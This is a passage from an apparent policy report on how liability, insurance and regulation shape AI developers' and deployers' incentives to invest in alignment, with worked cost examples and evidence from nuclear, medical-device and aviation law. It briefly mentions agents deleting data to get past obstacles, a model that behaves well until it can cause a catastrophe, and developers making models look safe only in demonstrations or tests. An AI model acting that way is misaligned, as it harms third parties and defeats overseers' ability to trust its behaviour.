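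A plaintiff could reply that courts may consider potential harm as well as actual harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the court upheld an award 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would kill is outside the lawsuit, so Weil's proposal would probably need a change in constitutional law. A legislature might do better to charge developers a fee based on a model's estimated risk when they release it. Setting the fee would require the same uncertain estimate but would not depend on an accident happening first.

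Punitive damages would still need to be insured, because a developer worth $5bn cannot pay $10bn, but some states, including California, do not allow companies to insure against them. Weil also concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that the method works poorly against dangers that are unlikely to cause a smaller accident first, such as a model that behaves well until it can cause a catastrophe.

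### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Utilities and reactor makers were unwilling to build plants because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell enough cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this with four measures. Congress has since changed them several times and in 2024 extended them to 2065.

| Measure | How it works | Effect on incentives |
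|---|---|---|
| Channelling | The operator's cover pays whoever is legally at fault | Strong for the operator, weak for the reactor's designer |
| Required insurance | The operator buys $500m of cover for each site | Good if the premium reflects safety |
| Industry pool | After a larger accident, operators owe up to about $158m per reactor | Gives operators a reason to watch one another |
| Cap | Liability ends at about $16bn | None for harm above the cap |

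Nuclear law channels liability to the operator, so victims do not have to find out whether a valve maker, a reactor designer or a utility caused the accident. For the most serious accidents, operators also give up the defence that they were careful. But if the operator's insurance covers a designer's mistakes, the designer has little reason of its own to improve the design. Nuclear operators are large companies that can demand changes from their suppliers, but AI deployers usually cannot do the same with a developer, so a similar law for AI should channel liability to the developer.

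The pool has mixed effects on safety. The United States has roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, so the owner of the reactor that fails pays only about 1% of the pool's share of the loss, whether it was careful or careless. But every operator loses money when another has a serious accident, which gives operators a reason to monitor each other. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect members' plants and rate them. Fear of stricter regulation and of losing public support probably motivated that decision at least as much as the pool did.

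If five frontier AI developers formed a pool, each would pay 20% of any member's pooled loss, giving it a much stronger reason to monitor the others. But AI developers compete far more than utilities do and would be reluctant to let rivals inspect their training methods. Independent inspectors could monitor them instead, and contributions could depend on the inspectors' findings.

The cap makes nuclear power cheaper than it would be if operators paid for all the harm they might cause. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the American cap. Congress has promised only to consider what to do about losses above the cap. The cap is less dangerous for nuclear power than it would be for AI, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license each reactor and can shut it down. Copying the cap without that supervision would leave almost nothing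 to deter the largest AI disasters.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Many companies already have insurance that might cover harm from AI, because ordinary liability policies often don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to remove it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Berkley's wording would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

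Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian startup, began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Such a policy might not help a company whose chatbot was dangerous from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, has written a safety standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it and offers insurance to companies that pass.

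These policies mostly suit deployers. Frontier developers have more trouble finding enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Insurers can absorb a large loss at one company. They worry much more that one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of losses at once, because insurance relies on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

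Supporters of compulsory insurance often argue that insurers would regulate developers privately by inspecting them and charging careless ones more. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case in 2012, arguing that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments because they have data and lose money when they misjudge a risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers regulate safety much less than scholars suppose, partly because inspections are expensive and competitors can copy what an insurer learns.

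Cyber insurance is probably the closest test, and it supports both sides. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication (a second check at login), a cheap precaution that insurers could easily verify. But when Romanosky and colleagues examined American insurers' pricing documents in 2019, they found that premiums depended a good deal on a customer's size and industry, and only sometimes on its security. Some insurers charged a flat rate, while others adjusted the price according to a security questionnaire.

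AI insurers have fewer past claims to learn from than other insurers, and they rarely publish their pricing formulas, so there is little public evidence that a safer model earns a lower premium. Audits give companies some reason to improve, since failing one can leave them without cover. But auditors, like courts, can check filters more easily than alignment, so insurers are likely to reward the same visible precautions that negligence law does.

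Insurers could reward alignment indirectly by charging deployers different premiums for using different models. An insurer with claims from thousands of deployers would eventually learn which models cause fewer accidents, even if it knew nothing about how they were trained. If a safer model reduced a deployer's premium by $2m a year, the deployer would pay up to $2m a year more for it, and the developer could recover the cost of its alignment work. This would work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as deleted databases.

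Relying on insurers would not work for catastrophes, because an insurer loses no more than the policy's limit. With a $300m policy, it loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $1bn or $1 trillion, so it has a reason to make both less likely but no reason to work harder at preventing the larger one. Insurers could be useful regulators of ordinary AI accidents, but preventing the worst ones would still require a public regulator that can inspect a model and stop its release.

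## Calculating which allocation makes developers invest in alignment

If a developer and a deployer can both pay damages, the liability rule determines which of them has a financial reason to take care. In the invented example, an agent has a 4% chance each year of doing $100m of damage. Alignment costs the developer $1.2m a year and cuts that chance by 2 percentage points. Monitoring costs the deployer $0.6m a year and cuts it by 1 point. The combined cost of precautions and expected harm is lowest when both companies take care, at $2.8m a year.

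### Results without bargaining

Suppose the companies cannot bargain with each other over safety. Each then takes its precaution only if this lowers its own expected liability by more than the precaution costs.

If the developer alone is strictly liable, alignment saves it $2.0m a year (2% of $100m), so it spends the $1.2m on alignment. The deployer owes nothing and therefore doesn't monitor the agent. The total cost is $3.2m, made up of $1.2m for alignment and $2.0m of remaining expected harm.

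If the deployer alone is strictly liable, it monitors the agent, because monitoring costs $0.6m a year and saves it $1.0m. The developer has no reason to pay for alignment. The total cost is $0.6m for monitoring plus $3.0m of expected harm, or $3.6m. A statute that shields the developer but leaves the deployer liable has the same result.

Splitting strict liability equally does worse than placing all of it on either company. Alignment would save the developer only $1.0m but cost $1.2m, and monitoring would save the deployer only $0.5m but cost $0.6m. Neither company takes care, so the total cost is $4.0m.

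An uneven split would not get both companies to take care, because the developer needs more than 60% of the liability before alignment pays and the deployer needs more than 60% before monitoring pays. The economist Bengt Holmström described the general problem in 1982. When several people contribute to one result, no way of dividing the whole result among them gives everyone the right incentive. An equal split can still work for cheap precautions, since a company with half the liability will take any precaution that prevents harm worth more than twice what the precaution costs.

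Negligence avoids this problem because a company that takes care owes nothing. Suppose a court can observe both precautions and requires both. If the deployer monitors the agent, a developer that skips alignment has a 3% chance of owing $100m, an expected bill of $3.0m, so it would rather spend $1.2m on alignment. If the developer does the alignment work, a deployer that skips monitoring has an expected bill of $2.0m, so it would rather spend $0.6m on monitoring. Both companies take care, and the victim bears the remaining $1.0m of expected harm. Both would still take care if courts excused accidents that the missing precaution would not have prevented, because the expected bill would be $2.0m for skipping alignment and $1.0m for skipping monitoring.

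But if the court can observe monitoring and not alignment, Weil's objection to negligence applies. The developer skips the alignment work, only the deployer takes care, and the total rises to $3.6m.

Another rule would make the developer strictly liable to the victim but let it recover the loss from a deployer that carelessly failed to monitor the agent. A deployer that skips monitoring then expects to pay $2.0m, so it spends the $0.6m on monitoring. Because the deployer monitors, the developer can expect to bear any loss itself. It expects to pay $3.0m without alignment work (3% of $100m) and $2.2m with it ($1.2m for the work plus 1% of $100m), so it invests in alignment.

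| Rule | Who takes care | Precautions | Expected harm | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone strictly liable | Developer | $1.2m | $2.0m | $3.2m |
| Deployer alone strictly liable, or developer shielded | Deployer | $0.6m | $3.0m | $3.6m |
| Strict liability split equally | Neither | $0 | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Negligence, court can observe both precautions | Both | $1.8m | $1.0m | $2.8m |
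| Negligence, court can observe only monitoring | Deployer | $0.6m | $3.0m | $3.6m |
| Developer strictly liable, with recourse against a careless deployer | Both | $1.8m | $1.0m | $2.8m |

Strict liability with recourse is the best of these rules for alignment, because it reaches the lowest total without requiring a court to decide how much alignment work was enough. The court has to judge only the deployer's monitoring, which is much easier to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes from Shavell's work that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party without liability will tend to invest too little. Its example is a human supervisor who is liable for approving an agent's last step, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

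In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose nearly the same rule for robots. Operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. In their model, operators and victims take efficient care and the manufacturer invests efficiently in safety research, even though no court assesses that research. Under their rule, the victim of a careless operator collects from the operator, whereas with recourse the developer pays first. They assume that a person has some control over the robot, so the model fits a supervised coding agent better than one that runs for weeks unwatched.

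Guerra and colleagues find that careful operators will use robots too much, the same problem Shavell found with negligence. The manufacturer can correct this by charging for each use. This would be easy for many AI developers, who already charge deployers by the amount of text their models process. If the agent in the example performed one million tasks a year, an extra $1 per task would cover the remaining $1.0m of expected harm. Developers can therefore pass the cost of accidents to deployers through prices. Guerra and colleagues argue that it is much harder for operators to give a manufacturer an incentive to do more research.

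### When the deployer cannot pay

Joint and several liability restores the developer's incentive when the deployer is insolvent. Suppose a court divides strict liability equally between them and the deployer has no money. Under several liability, the developer pays only $50m, so alignment saves it $1.0m, which is less than the work costs, and it skips the work. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the whole $100m and recovers nothing from the deployer. Alignment then saves it $2.0m, so it does the work. The deployer still doesn't monitor the agent because it has nothing to lose, but the total expected cost falls from $4.0m to $3.2m.

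If the deployer can pay its half, joint and several liability makes no difference to safety. The developer pays $100m and recovers $50m through contribution, so it again bears too little of the loss to make it do the alignment work. With an equal split, the developer does the work only if the deployer can contribute less than $40m. Oddly, this gives a developer more reason to make its model safe when its customers are poor.

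Strict liability with recourse doesn't have this defect. A deployer with less than $30m would skip monitoring, because a 2% chance of losing everything it owns would cost it less than $0.6m on average. But the developer would then bear more than $70m of each loss, so it would still do the alignment work.

### Paying for safety by contract

Companies can bargain, and this could change most of the results in the table. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law makes liable. Suppose the deployer alone is liable. Alignment would save it $2.0m and cost the developer $1.2m, so both gain if the deployer pays the developer any amount in between to invest in alignment. With a payment of $1.6m, each is $0.4m better off. The deployer also monitors the agent, and the total falls from $3.6m to $2.8m.

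Bargaining can also lead the developer to invest under an equal split of liability. The developer would lose $0.2m by doing the alignment work, but the deployer would gain $1.0m and could easily cover that loss.

This works only if the two companies together bear the loss. Under a negligence rule, if the court can observe only monitoring, a deployer that monitors the agent owes nothing. Alignment would prevent $2.0m of harm, but all of that benefit would go to victims, so neither company would pay for it. The victims cannot pay either, because nobody knows before the accident who they will be. A liability shield covering both companies would also leave them with no financial reason to invest in alignment.

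Even a deployer that bears the whole loss may be unable to buy alignment, because it cannot verify that the model is aligned. A developer could take the $1.6m, spend $0.2m making the model behave well in demonstrations and keep the rest. If the contract required a certain score on a safety test, the developer would have a reason to train for the test. A better contract would have the developer promise to pay for accidents, provided that the deployer monitored the agent. This would recreate strict liability with recourse. Developers' standard terms usually limit what the developer owes instead.

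Free-riding is another obstacle. Suppose 20 deployers use the same model, and each has a 4% chance of causing a $5m accident. The expected harm is still $4.0m, and alignment would still prevent $2.0m of it, but each deployer would save only $0.1m. None would pay $1.2m alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay, since they all get the same model. The developer could sell a safer version for an extra $80,000 a year and earn $1.6m if everyone bought it. But this brings back the problem of verification, because the deployers would have to believe that it was safer.

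*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds a similar problem with deployers' own checks on AI systems. A company pays the full cost of its checks, but others also benefit from the tools, precedents and knowledge about safety that the checks produce. If each deployer also bears only a fraction of the harm its systems cause, companies across the economy do too little checking.

A developer with market power can refuse to negotiate. It may still improve its model if it can charge more for a safer one, but the economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist chooses quality to suit the customers most likely to leave, not its average customer. If those customers use an agent to sort emails, they will value alignment much less than a hospital does, and the developer will probably provide too little. But a strong bargaining position also lets the developer keep more of the benefit of a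 safer model, which gives it more reason to invest.

### Two models of the AI supply chain

Two formal models examine these bargains in more detail. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that sells access to a model to at least two competing firms. In this report's terms, the provider is the developer and the firms are deployers. They act in this order:

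1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each deployer negotiates its own fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

Only the deployers bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputations and penalties. The developer still has a reason to make its model safer, because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer model. But it may invest too little in safety, because it receives only part of the benefit. The deployers would gain as a group by paying the developer to invest more, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has already invested.

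Tsoy's formulas show how large the shortfall can be. Let φ be the developer's share of the gain from each deal, and let ρ, between 0 and 1, measure how useful the developer's general safety training is for a deployer's particular task. If deployers pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training themselves, the developer invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. If φ and ρ are both one half, it invests a quarter of that amount.

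In this case the deployers make up the whole difference, so the final product is equally safe but costs more to make. That seems too optimistic for alignment. A deployer can train a travel chatbot not to give legal advice, but a deployer that only sends requests to the developer's servers probably can't correct an agent's tendency to delete data to get past obstacles.

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable as well. If the law merely moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, nobody's safety investment or profit changes, because the developer raises its fees to cover what it expects to pay. This differs from the result that an equal split leaves neither company with enough reason to take care, because in the appendix the developer and each deployer negotiate over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. They can therefore agree on the same safety work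 however the liability is split, as Coase would predict.

Adding new liability, instead of moving it, encourages investment because each prevented accident saves more money. But the extra cost makes the product less profitable and reduces sales, so there is less to gain from investing. The encouragement is stronger when safety training can prevent most of the accidents that the new liability covers. If it can't, the liability works more like a tax on using AI.

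Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards never reduce investment, as long as the companies stay in the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak standard can make products less safe. In their simplest model, a developer first brings a product to some level of safety, and one deployer then makes it safer. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. Customers pay more for safer products, so the model sets revenue equal to the final level of safety.

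Suppose the developer and the deployer share the revenue equally. With no regulation, each improves safety by 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already achieves. The developer can stop all its safety work, because the deployer will have to reach 0.49 by itself. This costs the deployer 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while safety falls to 0.49. A weaker standard of 0.38 would lower safety to that level.

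In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies also renegotiate their shares of revenue once they know the standard. Safety again falls to 0.49, and the developer takes about 88% of the revenue. But if both companies face standards, with the developer required to reach 0.5 and the deployer 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have preferred this outcome even without regulation, but neither could trust the other to spend the money.

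| Standard, with revenue shared equally | Developer's improvement | Deployer's improvement | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simple cost formula that Laufer and colleagues use and to their treatment of competition and bargaining. The main difference seems to be how a deployer reacts when the developer does less. In Laufer and colleagues' example, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that does less gets a less safe product and less revenue. A weak standard removes that penalty by forcing the deployer to fill the gap. Tsoy's deployers already fill the gap without regulation, so a weak standard gives the developer no new reason to do less.

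It also matters whether the payment terms are set before or after the developer invests. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue shares beforehand. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set afterwards, so a developer that leaves more work to its customers has to accept a lower fee. Tsoy's model seems realistic for a bank that negotiates its own contract, while a startup that pays list prices is closer to the deployer in Laufer and colleagues' model.

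A duty of care for deployers could backfire, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. A weak duty could let developers leave safety to their customers, much as a weak standard does. But neither model describes a lawsuit. Both assume that companies always obey the standards, and neither includes a court that might fail to notice carelessness. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows. The results therefore provide little evidence about the rare, severe accidents that worry Weil most.

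### Harm to users and harm to third parties

When a company harms its customers, they can punish it by leaving. Suppose an accident does $100m of harm to a developer's customers and also costs the developer $40m in lost business. If alignment is worth the cost only when the developer stands to lose more than $60m, it would do the work if it were liable for more than 20% of the harm. If the accident instead injures strangers and costs the developer no business, it must be liable for more than 60%.

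In some economic models, liability for harm to customers doesn't change how much a company invests in safety. If customers know exactly how dangerous a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one, and its maker will lose as much as it would have paid in damages. Users of AI rarely know this much. Someone choosing between two chatbots can't see how often each one encourages delusions, and a lonely teenager may keep using the one that is harming him. Without liability, developers therefore lose only part of what they would have paid in damages for harm to users.

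Third parties have even less influence. The car rental businesses in the PocketOS case did not choose the coding agent and could not have switched to a safer one. Both formal models assume that safety is good for business. If safety added nothing to revenue in Laufer and colleagues' basic model, neither company would spend anything on it without regulation. The same would happen in Tsoy's model if accidents cost the deployers nothing. Liability matters most where the market gives companies no reason to invest in safety, which supports the focus on third parties in the CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act drafts.

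Safer models do not always reduce total harm, even to users. In another appendix, Tsoy finds that when a model becomes safer and therefore cheaper to use, companies use it more. If safety training can't prevent most accidents, the extra use can cause more harm than the training prevents.

### Which precautions each rule rewards

A liable developer will look for the cheapest way to reduce its damages, which may not be alignment. It could instead add filters, make the model refuse more requests, publish disclaimers or stop selling the agent for risky work.

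| Rule | Precautions it rewards most |
|---|---|
| Developer strictly liable | Whatever prevents harm most cheaply, including alignment, filters and withdrawal from risky uses |
| Negligence | Tests, filters and monitoring that a court can check |
| Liability for failing to warn | Disclaimers and instructions |
| Liability for users' misuse | Refusals and suspension of dangerous accounts |
| Deployer alone liable | Monitoring and limits on what the agent can do |
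| Developer strictly liable, with recourse | The developer's cheapest precautions, plus monitoring by the deployer |

Suppose the developer in the example can also install a filter for $0.3m a year. The filter would prevent half of the accidents that alignment prevents, and no others. If the developer alone is strictly liable, its total cost would be $3.3m with the filter, $3.2m with alignment and $3.5m with both, so it chooses alignment. Under negligence, if the court can see only whether the developer has a filter, the developer spends $0.3m on one and owes nothing.

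If the filter cost only $0.1m, a strictly liable developer would choose it too, because its total cost would be $3.1m. Strict liability therefore rewards alignment only when alignment is better value than the alternatives. On these figures the filter would also be better for society. But filters mostly catch failures that a developer has already thought of, while better alignment may prevent some that nobody predicted. A strictly liable developer has to pay for harm from both kinds of failure, so it has a reason to consider this advantage of alignment.

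Negligence law could reward some alignment work if courts examined training more closely. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's choice of training constraints, its provision for human oversight and the robustness of its safeguards are evidence of whether it took reasonable care. A court could then hold a developer liable for choosing a method it knew was brittle, but probably not for spending too little on a good one.

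Because strangers rarely see disclaimers, liability to third parties removes one of the cheapest ways to avoid paying without making the model safer.

Sometimes the best precaution is to stop selling an agent. Under strict liability with recourse, the developer pays $2.2m a year for alignment and expected damages. If the agent earns only $2.0m before those costs, the developer has to raise its price or withdraw it. A deployer that values the agent highly will pay the extra $0.2m, so a withdrawal would suggest that the people paying for the agent did not value it enough to justify its risks. Society as a whole might still have been better off with the agent if it also brought large benefits to people who don't pay for it.

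### How liability affects testing and records

Developers need to test their models to improve alignment, but a bad test result can later help a plaintiff. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that the companies that warn most honestly about their models create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. They expect company lawyers to push for less candour. They also report the opposite view, that developers can use their warnings to show they took the dangers seriously.

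The liability rule determines whether testing saves the developer money. Suppose a test costs $0.1m and would reveal a fault that $1.2m of alignment work can correct. If the deployer does no monitoring, the expected harm is $4.0m without the correction and $2.0m with it. Suppose also that, under negligence, a victim has only a 30% chance of proving carelessness if the developer never ran the test. The developer's expected damages are then 30% of $4.0m, or $1.2m. Testing and correcting the fault would cost $1.3m, so the developer saves $0.1m by not testing.

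If courts treated the missing test as evidence against the developer, and this raised the victim's chance of winning to 90%, not testing would cost the developer $3.6m. The developer would save $2.3m by running the test and correcting the fault. Strict liability encourages testing without such a rule. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $4.0m if it does nothing and $3.3m if it tests and corrects the fault, so it saves $0.7m by doing so.

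Yao's proposal to hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging resembles a rule that courts already apply to destroyed evidence. But in federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. The rule also doesn't help a plaintiff when the company never created the record.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a shipping case, is more useful against a company that chose not to look for problems. Two tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, and their barges sank. A federal appeals court held the owners liable even though many other tugs had no radios either. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer that ignores warning signs in its own data is in a weaker position than the tug owners, who merely failed to equip themselves to receive warnings. The case also supports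 a claim against a developer that failed to run an obvious test, though the plaintiff would still have to show what the test would have revealed.

Legislatures could specify which tests developers must run and how long they must keep the results. A developer would then gain little by avoiding a required test, though it could still avoid exploratory research that might reveal a new kind of failure. Courts could reduce that problem by reserving punitive damages for companies that hid or ignored a bad result.

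Strict liability with recourse would also encourage developers to keep records of how deployers use their agents. Guerra and colleagues point out that a manufacturer that pays for every accident except those caused by negligent operators has a strong reason to collect evidence of their negligence. It has less reason to keep evidence of its own model's faults. A developer seeking to recover money from a deployer should have to hand over the agent's complete log, because otherwise it could keep only the parts that show the deployer's mistakes.

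## Checking the prediction against other industries

The calculation depends on two assumptions, that a company spends more on safety when accidents cost it more and that people take less care when someone else pays. Economists have tested both in other industries, using research budgets, patents, new products and accident records, mostly from the United States since the 1970s. Nobody seems to have tested strict liability with recourse itself, and no study measures anything much like alignment.

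| Industry | Makers | Visibility of accidents | Speed of redesign | Usual victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | A few developers, many deployers | Often hidden in private chats and company logs | Days to months for a hosted model | Users and strangers |
| Large manufacturers | Many | Varies by product | Usually years | Mostly users |
| Medical implants | A few large material suppliers, many device makers | Slow to appear, then reported to a regulator | Years | Patients |
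| Small aircraft | Three main manufacturers | High, since federal investigators examine crashes | Years, and old planes stay in use | Pilots and passengers |

### Research spending and new products

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s to see whether those with higher liability costs spent more on research. At the average level of liability cost, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent $100m spent about $115m. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which suggests that firms were responding to claims about defective designs.

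The effect turned negative at very high liability costs. Having to pay moderate damages gives a firm a reason to look for a safer design, but if damages are high enough, the product is no longer worth selling. Ten groups of industries were at or near the turning point in the mid-1980s.

The study compares different firms in the same period, so its result may only reflect that research-heavy firms attract more claims. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate. He is also more pessimistic than the 15% figure suggests. He argues that courts distrust unfamiliar technology and that unpredictable awards guide firms poorly on which precautions to take.

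The turning point could affect AI companies very differently. An award that would ruin a company the size of Character.AI might only lead a much larger developer to spend more on research. The 15% figure is also weak evidence about alignment, because a developer could spend the extra money making its models more capable.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, provide better evidence about safety. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Mass lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. During them, the firms being sued were about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device of the type in dispute. Competitors' applications for that type also fell, but by less. Applications for other types did not fall, and new product introductions recovered soon after the lawsuits ended.

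Galasso and Luo found that devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, based on reports of deaths and injuries and on the number of safety patents. To check that lawsuits had caused the fall in new products, they ran two tests, both of which confirmed the fall. Each test used a rule that made suits less likely for reasons unrelated to firms' plans. The FDA had kept some injury reports in a database that the public could not search, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the agency's strictest review.

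This is fairly good evidence that suing a manufacturer can make its later products safer. The delay is partly because lawyers advise firms to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since the change may suggest that the old design was defective. The same concern could affect AI developers. They replace their models too often to wait seven years, but they might avoid explaining what they fixed.

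### Suppliers of general-purpose materials

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons began to find the implants breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from them in all. It won every case that went to trial, but defending the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost more than $40m.

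DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after similar litigation over silicone breast implants. In a survey of suppliers, about 60% were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured what this did to new implants. They sorted US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow categories and compared the implant categories with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants, where patients' fears might explain a fall. After 1990, each implant category produced about 0.98 patents a year, 36% fewer than the 1.54 expected from the trend in other devices. American firms' patents fell more than those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials abroad, so the loss of suppliers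 was probably an important cause. The suppliers' own polymer research did not fall, even at DuPont.

A simple model explains why the suppliers left. Suppose implant makers would pay anything from $0 to $1 for a unit of material, spread evenly across that range, and the supplier expects to lose l dollars in liability costs on each unit. At a price of p, a fraction 1 − p of the implant makers buy, so the supplier earns

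(p − l)(1 − p).

The supplier earns the most by charging (1 + l)/2, where l is its liability per sale in dollars. Without liability, it charges $0.50 and half of the potential customers buy. If l is $0.50, it charges $0.75 and a quarter of them buy. Once l reaches $1, no price is profitable, so the supplier leaves this market and continues to sell in its other markets.

A model developer similarly sells one general-purpose input to many industries, can't inspect every product built on it, and has many customers that could go bankrupt after a single accident. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same could happen. A developer that expected large claims over medical chatbots could forbid medical use and lose little revenue, which would leave startups making those chatbots without their main input.

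The parallel is weaker on control, because AI developers have more alternatives to withdrawal than the polymer suppliers had. DuPont could refuse to sell to Vitek, but it could not have made Vitek's implant safe by changing its own business practices. A developer can retrain a model that deletes data or encourages suicide. It can also charge more for risky uses if it knows what its customers are doing, whereas the polymer suppliers rarely charged different customers different prices.

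In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to bring the suppliers back. It protects a company that supplies raw materials or components for implants if the company did not help design, test or produce the implant and what it supplied was not itself dangerous or defective. The supplier can ask a court to dismiss a claim early, which matters because DuPont's costs came from how long it took to win its cases. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years. The evidence that the act caused this is only suggestive, because implant makers were also finding other materials and offering suppliers stronger indemnities.

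A similar law for AI would be much narrower than the liability shields lawmakers have proposed. It would protect a developer if a deployer connected a non-defective model to a hospital pump without limiting the dose, but not if the model exceeded a limit the deployer had set.

Moving liability to a supplier can also make its customers less careful. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) examines this problem in prescription drugs. If a drug company charges one price nationwide, moving liability from doctors to the company in one small state barely affects the price, but doctors there have less to fear from prescribing a risky drug. AI developers also tend to charge the same price everywhere. A single state that made only developers liable could therefore encourage careless deployment, unless developers could recover their losses from careless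 deployers.

### Pilots and aircraft makers

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product liability claims against the makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old. The makers had designed these planes long before and could do little to change them. If accidents fell after the Act ended most claims against a plane's maker, the likely reason was that the plane's owner or pilot had become more careful.

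Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, tested this with registration and accident records from 1982 to 2003. They sampled 20,000 planes and compared those over and under 18 years old, before and after the act, allowing for age, model and year of manufacture. The yearly chance of an accident was about 0.74%, and losing the right to sue reduced it by about 0.08 percentage points, or 11%. The reduction was almost the same for planes that turned 18 in later years. When they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no effect, which suggests that the result was not just due to planes turning 18. Their 2012 published version put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

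Owners stopped using some older planes and flew less at night. Pilots seem to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans more often, although the evidence comes only from planes that crashed. Minor accidents fell, but there was no measurable reduction in serious ones. A direct comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

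The study supports the idea that users of a product take more care when they can't sue its maker. But pilots are trained and licensed, and they risk their own lives. A deployer whose agent harms a stranger may lose nothing unless the law makes it pay, and the stranger usually can't take more care. The study also doesn't show whether makers would design new planes less carefully. An AI developer that hosts its model can change it at any time, so removing its liability would immediately weaken its incentive to take care. The closest equivalent to an old plane is an open model released years ago, which its developer can no longer fix.

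Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found a different way liability could make flying more dangerous. Aircraft makers' liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews conclude that this cut sales of new planes by 90%, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly homebuilt planes, which crash more often. A recession and high interest rates also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

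Something similar could happen with AI if liability made hosted models expensive and users switched to open models without safeguards. But developers retire old models much sooner than owners retire old planes.

### Where markets and regulation already work

Although Shavell modelled how liability improves care, *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, because firms already lose sales when their products hurt customers and many must also meet safety regulations. Studies of small aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine found little evidence that liability had made them safer.

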